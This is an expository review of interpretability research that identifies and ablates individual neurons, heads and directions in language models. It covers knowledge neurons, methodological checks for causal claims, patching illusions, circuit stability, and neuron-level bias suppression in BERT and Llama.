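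Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs hold complex "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Their tests don't fully support this conclusion. ROME rewrites the weights of an MLP block, so its failures aren't direct evidence about switching off neurons. A model might also store the two directions of a fact separately, so an edit could fail the symmetry test even if it found the right place for one direction. The tests do rule out the idea that a model stores a fact in a single location and reads it from there for every purpose, which is the idea that matters for a practical edit.

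Dai and colleagues found facts in the top layers when they intervened at the blank, while Meng and colleagues found them in the middle layers when they intervened at the subject. The two results are compatible because the interventions were at different positions, though Niu and colleagues count the difference in layers as evidence against the theory.

Later work by Kadir and colleagues summarises studies that found several neurons redundantly carrying the same fact, so that the model can still recall it after losing any one of them. This redundancy may be one reason the right answer kept most of its probability in BERT. They also cite evidence that models answering questions in several steps often use a shortcut that bypasses the knowledge neurons.

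*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that process images. It scores a set of neurons on how far removing them suppresses the target knowledge and how much other knowledge remains. One earlier method preserved other knowledge best but suppressed the target less. This doesn't necessarily make the method precise, because the neurons it chose may just have little effect.

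### Do different kinds of reasoning use different neurons?

Han and colleagues tested whether language models separate language from reasoning, as the human brain seems to. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning.

For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They cite the method's near-best results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), a standard comparison of such searches. They then gave these neurons counterpart values while the model worked on a different task. For example, they could test neurons chosen for two-number addition on syllogisms or subject-verb agreement.

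This design answers an objection that applies to most ablation studies, which is that removing any important neurons might damage everything. Here are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six models:

| Neurons selected for | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
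| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Removing the neurons for language tasks had almost no effect on reasoning. Han and colleagues read the models' answers and found grammatical mistakes but largely sound reasoning. Removing the neurons for physical reasoning instead produced wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate set of social neurons is weaker.

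The neuron sets for different tasks are also only partly separate. Two tasks of the same kind had 12.9% of their combined neurons in common, so each shared a little under a quarter of its own neurons with the other. For tasks of different kinds, the overlap was 3.0%. Removing neurons also becomes less selective in its effects as the sets grow. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on tasks of the same kind and about 1.2 points on others, a ratio of more than twelve. Removing the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6.

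Another possible explanation is that tasks of the same kind share features besides the reasoning they require. For instance, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout of two worked examples followed by a third case. Neurons that respond to this layout, or that turn a description into a one-word label, could matter for all seven tasks without being involved in physical reasoning.

As a control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. The neurons for its language tasks still overlapped more with one another than with those for other tasks, but the separation among the three kinds of reasoning largely disappeared. They infer that the tasks produce the pattern only in a model that can solve them. They also checked how similar the prompts were in meaning and found that this didn't fully account for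 the overlap.

The second control is useful, but the first is less decisive than it seems. GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, so a search for neurons that make the two answers differ would find little in GPT-2, whether the larger models rely on reasoning or on a shared layout. Testing physical reasoning in several layouts would distinguish the two explanations.

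There is less evidence for the comparison with the brain than for the ablation results. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to the four groups based on general neuroscience knowledge about each brain network, and they note that many of the tasks have not been tested against brain recordings.

### One neuron, a whole head or a learned feature

All of these experiments assume that neurons are sensible units to intervene on. Kadir and colleagues had found between one and nine attention heads in each model, and they tested how much is lost by narrowing these to a single dimension, which they called a "neuron". They trained one simple classifier on the dimension whose ablation did the most damage and another on the whole heads. Each classifier had to detect from the activations alone whether the prompt asked for a domain name or IP address from a record.

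They then tried the same classifiers on hostnames from a different source, mixed with trivia questions. The scores are ROC-AUCs, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Model | One neuron, original data | One neuron, new data | Whole heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
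| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

In each of three models, a single neuron was a perfect detector on the original data. On the new data, one of these neurons was close to chance and another was well below it, tending to rank trivia above real network records. In Qwen3-8B, the most important neuron was no better than a randomly chosen one even on the original data, although the single head it belonged to worked perfectly.

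These scores measure what a neuron's activation reveals, not the effect of changing it, so an ablation might still have the same effect on the new records. The trivia questions also differ from the negative examples in the original data, so the hostnames may not be the only cause of the decline. But the results show that a neuron whose removal hurts a task isn't necessarily a reliable signal that the task is under way. Anyone who wants to monitor a model with one neuron would have to test the neuron's reliability separately.

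Polysemantic neurons raise a different problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, A, B and C, as arrows 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

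Setting neuron 1 to zero removes A completely, but it also changes B and C. B's arrow becomes (0, 0.87), and its strength along B's original direction falls from 1 to 0.75. C's strength along its own original direction falls by the same amount. No ablation of a single neuron can remove A without affecting B and C.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover the directions for A, B and C. It has more features than there are neurons, and ideally each feature represents one concept. A researcher could then subtract A's direction when A is present and leave B and C alone. In principle, this is more precise than switching off a neuron.

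The precision depends on the autoencoder, which researchers have to train separately for each part of the network they want to study. Unlike a neuron, which is part of the model, a feature is the autoencoder's estimate of what the model represents. If the autoencoder merges A with a related concept, removing the feature removes both. Grant and colleagues found that autoencoders can also move activations away from their natural states. A feature therefore isn't necessarily the better choice for affecting one particular output. Researchers can run the same ablation on the neuron and the feature to compare the damage to everything else.

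### Where a few neurons were enough

Small sets of neurons had large effects when researchers had chosen them for a narrow outcome. Twenty units were nearly enough to recognise one type of scene, and in the experiments on true and false statements, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Even then, the sets seldom explained the whole outcome, since some trees remained and *Dublin* kept some of its probability. Broader abilities involved far more neurons. Han and colleagues used sets that were a tiny share of each model but contained more than a thousand neurons each.

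Claims about a neuron's function have been less reliable than claims that it has an effect. Researchers found the problems when they changed the test. Niu and colleagues tested grammar instead of facts, and Kadir and colleagues used records from a different source. Repeating the original experiments on more examples of the same kind would not have revealed either problem.

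## Checks before a causal claim about a neuron

A neuron can seem important because of a programming mistake, a lucky sample or general damage to the network. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) looked for such errors in a program that ablates attention heads in GPT-2 small. The audit covers only heads, but each of its checks also applies to neurons.

### Did the code change the right thing?

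Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a list of 768, multiplies the list by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The multiplication mixes the heads together, so code that removes one head has to zero its 64 numbers before that step. The program that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, which does not remove the head.

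Suppose a block has two heads that produce 2 and 3, and its matrix returns their sum and their difference, (5, −1). Without the first head, the block should return (3, −3). Zeroing the first number of the result removes part of each head's contribution and gives (0, −1) instead.

Huang ran the faulty and corrected versions of the intervention on the same task. Their measured effects for the model's 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty version also changes the model's output. Huang's tests therefore check that the chosen head's internal values are zero and all other heads' values are unchanged. They also check that the original output returns exactly when the intervention is switched off.

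The same mistake can happen with MLP neurons if code zeroes one of the MLP block's outputs instead of a hidden unit. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, and every hidden unit can contribute to every output, so zeroing the 300th output does not ablate the 300th neuron.

### Can the outcome move?

Huang's main task was copying. The model read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. GPT-2 small succeeded on 99.5% of 200 examples. On a second task, adding two numbers up to 20, it never gave the right answer.

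The model's accuracy on arithmetic was already zero, so no ablation could lower it. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 44% and 1 in 1,700, both of which an ablation could still lower.

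A null result also needs a positive control, an intervention that should affect the same outcome. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows why, using Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Researchers have interpreted attention between two genes in such models as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs. He then ablated the highest-ranked heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes change when scientists suppress another gene.

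The ROC-AUC was 0.704 before any ablation, 0.704 without the top five heads and 0.701 without the top 50. Neither ablation changed the score significantly. But zeroing the MLP block in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005, a small but statistically significant drop, so the measurement could detect some kinds of damage.

But this control may not cover the heads that mattered. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If he calculated the outcome from that layer, nothing later in the model could affect it, which would explain why ablating every head in layer 14, or the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. Layer 8 comes earlier, so harm there doesn't show that the outcome could respond to changes in later layers. A control in the same layer as the units under test, or a later one, would be more convincing.

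Kendiukhov also checked that his interventions changed the model's internal values. Disrupting the top-ranked heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads. This is good evidence that the code worked, but the model's output is not the outcome he was measuring. He concedes that the study has no decisive positive control, in which the procedure would recover a known regulatory relationship.

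### Would comparable units do as much damage?

Removing almost any part of a network may do some harm. Huang therefore compared the five heads that most affected copying against 1,000 random sets of five heads, and against another 1,000 sets that excluded those five but had the same number of heads from each layer.

| Heads ablated, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of control sets |
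|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the control sets produced a fall that large, so the p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

The selected heads were likely to pass this test, because Huang had chosen them for their large effects. Huang matched the control heads by layer, but also matching them by the size of their output would have made the test stricter. Removing a very active neuron may do damage regardless of what information it carries, so random neurons can be too easy a comparison, as they probably were for the knowledge neurons. A researcher can avoid this by choosing control neurons from the same layer that add vectors of about the same length.

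Comparing against one random set is also not enough. When Kendiukhov ablated 20 random heads, the score fell from 0.704 to 0.697, and he concluded that the heads matching the database mattered less than random ones. But when he ablated 50 random heads, the score changed by only 0.0002. The first result may reflect those particular 20 heads more than random heads in general.

### Does the effect hold on new data?

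A search over many heads or neurons will always find some that look important, even if none has any effect. If the measurements for GPT-2's 144 heads were pure noise, the five highest would still average about two standard errors above zero. Among 36,864 neurons, the five highest would average about four standard errors. Testing those components on the data used to select them will make the same noise look like a real effect.

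Huang split the copying examples in half before measuring any effects, chose the heads on one half and tested them on the other. The 144 heads ranked in almost the same order on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Huang measured the fall of 0.412 on the second half, so it isn't an artefact of selection. Both halves use the same sentence pattern with different words, so the result isn't evidence about copying in ordinary text. Huang also didn't test whether another random split would select the same five heads.

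### Is the effect specific to the task?

Ablating the selected heads also reduced the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers, by about 0.273. That leaves 0.139 of the original 0.412 as an effect specific to copying. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least that large. Huang then committed to reporting the result of one more run, with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it.

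The positions of the five heads also suggest general disruption. Three are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11. Later layers build on the output of layers 0 and 1, so damage there is likely to affect many tasks. The five do not include L5H5, an induction head that helps GPT-2 small detect repeated names, although copying a repeated sequence is the standard task for induction heads.

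In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the same procedure selected five heads whose effect was much more specific to copying. Ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.586 for copying and by about 0.094 for arithmetic. No random set of heads produced as large a difference between the two tasks.

Arithmetic is a poor comparison task for both models because neither can do it. In GPT-2 small, the ablations reduced the typical probability of a right answer from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,200, but the probability was already too low for this drop to show a lost ability. A better test would use other tasks the model does well. Han and colleagues did this by ablating the neurons for one task while the model worked on another.

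### From an effect to a meaning

Even a specific effect doesn't show what a neuron represents. Researchers often infer that from the texts that activate the neuron most. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations.

Jing Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated them fitted the explanations. The "days of the week" neuron was active in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday.

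The high scores were possible because each one used ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "2000 and 2001", the error will go unnoticed unless "2001" appears in the random excerpts. If 1% of all excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts will.

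Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons encoded the concepts causally. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with *2024*. If a group of neurons encodes the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to *2001*. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did no better than random ones, while neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

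Activation patterns helped locate causally important neurons, but GPT-4's descriptions mostly did not. Even the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the study found no task in which changing a single neuron switched the answer. Requiring the answer to switch is strict, because a neuron could make *2001* far more likely without making it the top answer. Like accuracy near its floor, this measure could not detect such partial effects.

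When a neuron has several meanings, its label can depend on which texts a researcher examines. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest conflicting labels when they come from different datasets. Ablating the neuron on one task doesn't resolve the conflict, since its other meanings may not matter for that task.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

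Strongly activating examples are especially misleading when a neuron responds to the absence of a concept. Under the causal definition in *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given context if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. An image classifier might use such a neuron to distinguish an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel.

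Suppose a neuron adds 1 for a red coat, subtracts 1 for a spaniel's snout and sets negative results to zero. Its activation is 1 on a picture with only the coat and 0 on a picture with both. The pictures that activate it most all show red coats without snouts, so a researcher looking at them would call it a coat detector and miss the snout, which is half of what the neuron responds to.

Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking for inputs that minimize the neuron's value before the neuron sets negative values to zero. At that stage, a snout alone gives −1 and an empty picture gives 0, but both give 0 afterwards. They also suggest measuring how features in pictures of other classes affect the score for the class of interest. Spaniel pictures, unlike setter pictures, can show that a snout lowers the score for "Irish setter".

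Zeroing the neuron on a picture of a setter has the same immediate effect on later layers as adding a snout would have through this neuron. The ablation may therefore add a false sign of a spaniel when the researcher meant only to remove the sign of a red coat.

### A direction that works only when patched

One concept may involve many neurons, so researchers also patch directions. They change only the part of a layer's activations that lies along a chosen direction and leave the rest alone. If *h* is the vector of activations in the current run, *h′* is the vector on the other input and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

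$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can produce an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose one neuron is 1 on one kind of input and −1 on another, but its output weight is zero. A second neuron is always 0 and has an output weight of 2. Neither neuron contributes to the output on either kind of input, and patching either one alone changes nothing.

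Suppose we patch along the diagonal, *v* = (0.71, 0.71), from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0). The positions along the diagonal are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × *v*, or (1, 1). The new state is (0, 1), and the pair now contributes 2. The difference between the inputs comes from the first neuron, which the output ignores, and the effect comes from the second, which never normally changes. The patch still makes the diagonal seem to carry the difference between the inputs.

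There is plenty of room for this in a real MLP block. The output matrix in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn a direction in the layer-8 MLP on the indirect-object task. They patched it between sentences in which the two names trade places:

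| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction, without the part the output ignores | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the ignored part | 127.5% |

When they removed the ignored part of each direction, the MLP direction lost most of its effect and the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. They concluded that the MLP direction was an "interpretability illusion" and that the residual-stream direction really does represent name order. They also suggested that a similar dormant pathway explains why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

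*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this test can also reject a real representation. Its example is a three-neuron network from the original paper, in which an input *x* produces the state (*x*, 0, *x*). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output equals *x*. Patching the third neuron's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. After removal of the part of that neuron's direction that the output weights ignore, the patch changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

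Their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than 1, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the vector would make the loss larger, but after rescaling, the formula gives 5, the full effect. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, so we can't tell from this small network whether the test distinguishes real representations from false ones.

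They also argue more generally that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that tracks a real concept may well include some of that variation. They note that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several components carry the same signal, and three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

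Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because the patch reveals a real fact about the network, which is fair if the aim is to control the output. But patching the whole MLP doesn't move the answer in the same direction, so the result is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally uses this block to represent name order. Patching one neuron from a matched input can't combine two neurons in this way, but forcing that neuron far outside its usual range can create an unnatural state with the same problem.

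### Do the findings survive new prompts and samples?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat a search. Their circuits consist of connections between components. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection often varied across inputs by about half its average size. Gradient-based estimates were noisier, and their standard deviation often exceeded their mean. These figures are for connections, so they don't apply directly to neurons.

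The average can be precise despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a search usually keeps only connections above some cutoff, so small shifts in the averages can change which borderline connections it keeps.

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Circuits found from bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original data, had an average overlap of 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 between new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 between paraphrased prompts, though the last figure excludes subject–verb agreement because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for that task.

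The choice of method mattered even more. In a chat version of Llama with about a billion parameters, some circuits overlapped by less than 0.1 with the median circuit across methods. However, the circuits for the indirect-object task had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Since none of them reproduced the behaviour well, it is less surprising that they differed.

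Better methods can reduce the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method whose circuits are more consistent on resampled data and reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as those from an established method. It also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so combining templates may hide real differences. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 on image classification. Those runs differed only in their random seeds, and the method leaves out components whose inclusion is uncertain, so the figure doesn't show how well the circuits would generalise to new images.

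Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. For a single neuron, the researcher can report how often the search selects the neuron in such samples and how much its effect varies across prompts and templates.

### Necessary, sufficient, specific or general?

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. All four require code that changes the intended value, an outcome that can change, matched controls, and data not used to select the neuron. The last column applies the checklist to the five heads Huang selected in GPT-2 small.

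| Claim | Test | Huang's five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Replace the unit's value while the model shows the behaviour, and see whether the behaviour disappears | Partly: ablating one head cut the right word's probability by about a third on average |
| Sufficient | Put the unit's clean value into a run without the behaviour, and see whether the behaviour returns | Not tested |
| Specific | Repeat the intervention on other tasks that the model does well | Not established: arithmetic was the only comparison, and the difference was unreliable |
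| General | Repeat the test with new samples, templates and replacement values | Held for new words in the same template; the rest untested |

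## Finding and suppressing neurons that carry social bias

If a few neurons carry a stereotype, a developer might be able to switch them off without retraining the model. Several research groups have tried this, mostly with the same procedure:

1. Write prompts that mention a demographic group or invite the model to name one.
2. Score each neuron by how much it contributes to the biased answer.
3. Select the neurons with the highest scores.
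4. Suppress them, by setting their activations to zero or another fixed value or by scaling them down.
5. Measure the bias again, together with the model's general ability.

The last step must also measure the model's ability, because an edit that removes a bias can remove useful information with it. In the invented loan network, the whole penalty for women passes through neuron B, but so does all the information about income. Zeroing B gives every applicant a score of 0, which treats women and men alike but makes the network useless.

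Vig and colleagues scored neurons by changing them one at a time. Most later methods score neurons with gradients and intervene only on the selected group, so the intervention tests the group as a whole and not each neuron in it.

### Scoring a gap or a single answer

In *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They made 193,800 prompts by combining 17 templates, 600 adjectives and 19 pairs of groups, such as female and male or Asian and European. A typical prompt was "The Gender of this lonely person is ___".

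Their score applies integrated gradients to the gap between the two groups' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2 = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar{w}) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar{w})\big|}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(d_1 \mid \alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the first group's name when the activation is α times its normal value. Liu and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

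As written, the formula changes only one neuron, so the integral equals the normal gap minus the gap with that neuron set to zero. Suppose a model gives *female* a probability of 0.30 and *male* 0.10, and zeroing the neuron changes these to 0.26 and 0.12. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, so the neuron's score is 0.06. The score therefore estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, which is how Liu and colleagues later suppress it.

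But a smaller gap doesn't always mean less bias. If zeroing another neuron halved both probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.05, that neuron would score 0.10, although *female* would still be three times as likely as *male*. The gap may also have nothing to do with the adjective. A model could give *African* a higher probability than *Caucasian* after any adjective because the word is more common.

Liu and colleagues selected every neuron whose score was at least a fifth of the highest score. In BERT, this gave an average of 1.09 neurons for gender and 14.57 for ethnicity. As with knowledge neurons, these counts depend partly on the cutoff, since one neuron with a very high score raises the threshold for all the others.

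Many of the selected neurons stayed the same when the template changed. About 11 of the 14.57 neurons for ethnicity in BERT recurred, though only 1.13 of the 3.17 for physical appearance in RoBERTa did. But changing the pair of groups or the type of adjective reduced the overlap for ethnicity in BERT to 0.34 neurons, so the search didn't find a general set of "ethnicity neurons" that a developer could switch off once.

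Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to stereotypes. They took 1,018 stereotypes from the bias benchmark CrowS-Pairs and had a language model write ten prompts for each. For the claim that young people lack a work ethic, one prompt was "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic". In four versions of BERT, they found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype.

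Their score uses only the stereotyped group's probability, so a neuron that helps BERT produce the words *young people* in any sentence could score highly. Liu and colleagues' gap score avoids this problem because a neuron that adds the same amount to both groups' probabilities scores zero.

### What zeroing changed in BERT

Liu and colleagues tested their edits on StereoSet, a benchmark with sentences like "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". The choices are a stereotype (*soft*), an anti-stereotype (*determined*) and an unrelated word (*fish*). The stereotype score is the percentage of cases where the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language score measures how often the model gives a meaningful choice a higher probability than the unrelated one, and its ideal is 100.

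| Model | Stereotype score, before and after | Language score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9, 52.8 | 87.3, 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5, 57.4 | 91.7, 91.4 |
| FairBERTa | 58.6, 53.4 | 91.9, 91.1 |

Zeroing the neurons moved the score about 60% of the way to 50 in BERT and FairBERTa and 40% in RoBERTa, while language ability fell by less than one point. In a separate check on FairBERTa, zeroing the neurons selected for gender and negative adjectives shrank the probability gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Intervening on random neurons had little effect, but random neurons are probably a weak comparison here, as they are for knowledge neurons.

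Liu and colleagues also tried standard integrated gradients, selecting neurons for each group separately and zeroing all of them. This brought RoBERTa's stereotype score to 53.8, closer to the ideal of 50 than their own method did. But the language score fell from 91.7 to 30.6, which is worse than choosing at random. The stereotype score is meaningless here because the model usually prefers an irrelevant word, such as *fish*, to one that makes sense.

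FairBERTa is a version of RoBERTa trained on text designed to counter stereotypes. The search selected about as many neurons in FairBERTa (10.06) as in RoBERTa (10.35), but 26% of FairBERTa's were in the first two layers, compared with 2.9% of RoBERTa's. Liu and colleagues suggest that FairBERTa is less biased because its bias neurons have moved away from the output. The cutoff is relative, so the search would select the same neurons even if every neuron's score halved, and the similar counts therefore don't show that the amount of bias stayed the same.

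Voria and colleagues zeroed the neurons for a whole category of stereotypes at once, such as age or religion. They measured perplexity on the missing group name. For a single word, perplexity is 1 divided by the word's probability. As a control, they used prompts about stereotypes from other categories.

| Model | Neurons zeroed, on average | Perplexity increase, same category | Perplexity increase, other categories |
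|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, cased | 18.4 | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| BERT base, uncased | 15.2 | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| BERT large, cased | 15.1 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| BERT large, uncased | 12.8 | 1.75 | 1.42 |

It isn't clear what these ratios mean. Voria and colleagues describe 1.93 as an increase of about 93%, but they also report 0.97 for a fine-tuned model whose perplexity supposedly rose, so 1.93 may mean an increase of 193%. Either way, the control prompts were affected too, almost as strongly in the uncased base model. The neurons are therefore less specific to one category than the researchers conclude.

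Perplexity can also rise without any reduction in bias. If *young people* and *old people* both became half as likely, perplexity would double for each, but the ratio between their probabilities would stay the same.

Voria and colleagues also tested whether the edits harmed five software-engineering tasks, using BERT large both with and without training for each task. The table shows the average change in accuracy:

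| Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detecting uncivil messages | −0.06 |
| Detecting a heated or disrespectful tone | −0.20 |
| Classifying software requirements | +0.04 |
| Classifying sentiment | −0.23 |
| Filling in missing words in requirements | +0.03 |

They describe the changes as within 2% to 3%, but a fall of 0.23 is 23 percentage points. That figure is the average of no change in the model trained for sentiment and a fall of 0.46 in the untrained one. BERT probably can't classify sentiment reliably without that training, so the trained model's result is more relevant to users of such a tool. The tests measured only accuracy, so they show that the edit did little harm to the trained models, but not whether it made them treat groups more equally.

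### From cue to group, and from group to output

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two forms of bias in models that generate text from left to right, the type used in newer chatbots. A model may predict a person's group from a stereotyped word, or it may generate different text about people because of their group. The second form is close to a violation of counterfactual fairness.

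The forward method gives the model a cue about a person, such as *sensitive*, and has the model predict the person's gender. The entropy *H* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the groups, and the method applies integrated gradients to 1/*H*. With two groups at 50% each, *H* is 0.69 and 1/*H* is 1.44. At 90% and 10%, *H* falls to 0.33 and 1/*H* rises to about 3.1. A neuron scores highly if it makes the model more certain of one group.

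In the backward method, the prompt names a group and the model chooses a cue. The method scores each neuron by its contribution to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's cue distributions for the different groups. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest cues and kept those that gave the lowest entropy. For gender in Llama 3.1 8B, these included *gentle*, *nurturing* and *cheerleader*. But low entropy can also reflect a word's meaning. The top adjectives for religion included *evangelical*, which normally refers to a kind of Christian, so a model would be wrong to give every religion the same probability.

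The intervention changes the vector that enters the projection layer, the final step that turns a vector into word scores. The "neurons" here are coordinates of this vector, not MLP hidden units. The highest-scoring coordinates are fixed at a constant between −2 and 2. The settings chosen for Llama 3.1 on StereoSet changed 10% to 30% of the 4,096 coordinates, or roughly 400 to 1,200. This is a much larger intervention than zeroing a few neurons in BERT.

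The table gives the stereotype score followed by the language score. The last column shows Lin and colleagues' rerun of the method Liu and colleagues developed for BERT.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Forward | Backward | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 77.3, 100.0 | 68.8, 100.0 | 69.8, 98.4 | 77.3, 100.0 |
| Nationality | 68.4, 98.1 | 64.9, 97.1 | 63.2, 95.4 | 69.6, 97.9 |
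| Profession | 77.0, 97.5 | 67.9, 96.1 | 71.6, 95.6 | 76.5, 97.8 |
| Religion | 56.9, 91.1 | 51.4, 93.7 | 49.3, 92.4 | 61.6, 92.4 |

The older method barely changed gender, nationality or profession bias, and it made religious bias worse. In Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the gender score from 82.4 to 44.7, but the language score also fell, from 97.7 to 66.4. Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent rerun would be useful. Still, success in BERT clearly doesn't guarantee success in other models.

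Removing biased information doesn't fully explain their own gains, part of which may come from a general shift in which words the model prefers. The projection layer is linear, so fixing a coordinate removes its variation between prompts and adds a constant amount to each word's score. Fixing it at zero only removes the variation. For nationality, forward selection with zero left the stereotype score between 68.0 and 69.4, close to the original 68.4, and the score fell to 64.9 only with a constant of 1. For religion, three of the four settings with zero moved the score further from 50.

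Some of the test sets are also small. The percentages for religion correspond to 41 stereotyped choices out of 72 before the edit and 38 out of 74 after it. Lin and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings and had too few sentences about religion to set some aside for choosing a combination, so chance could easily explain this difference.

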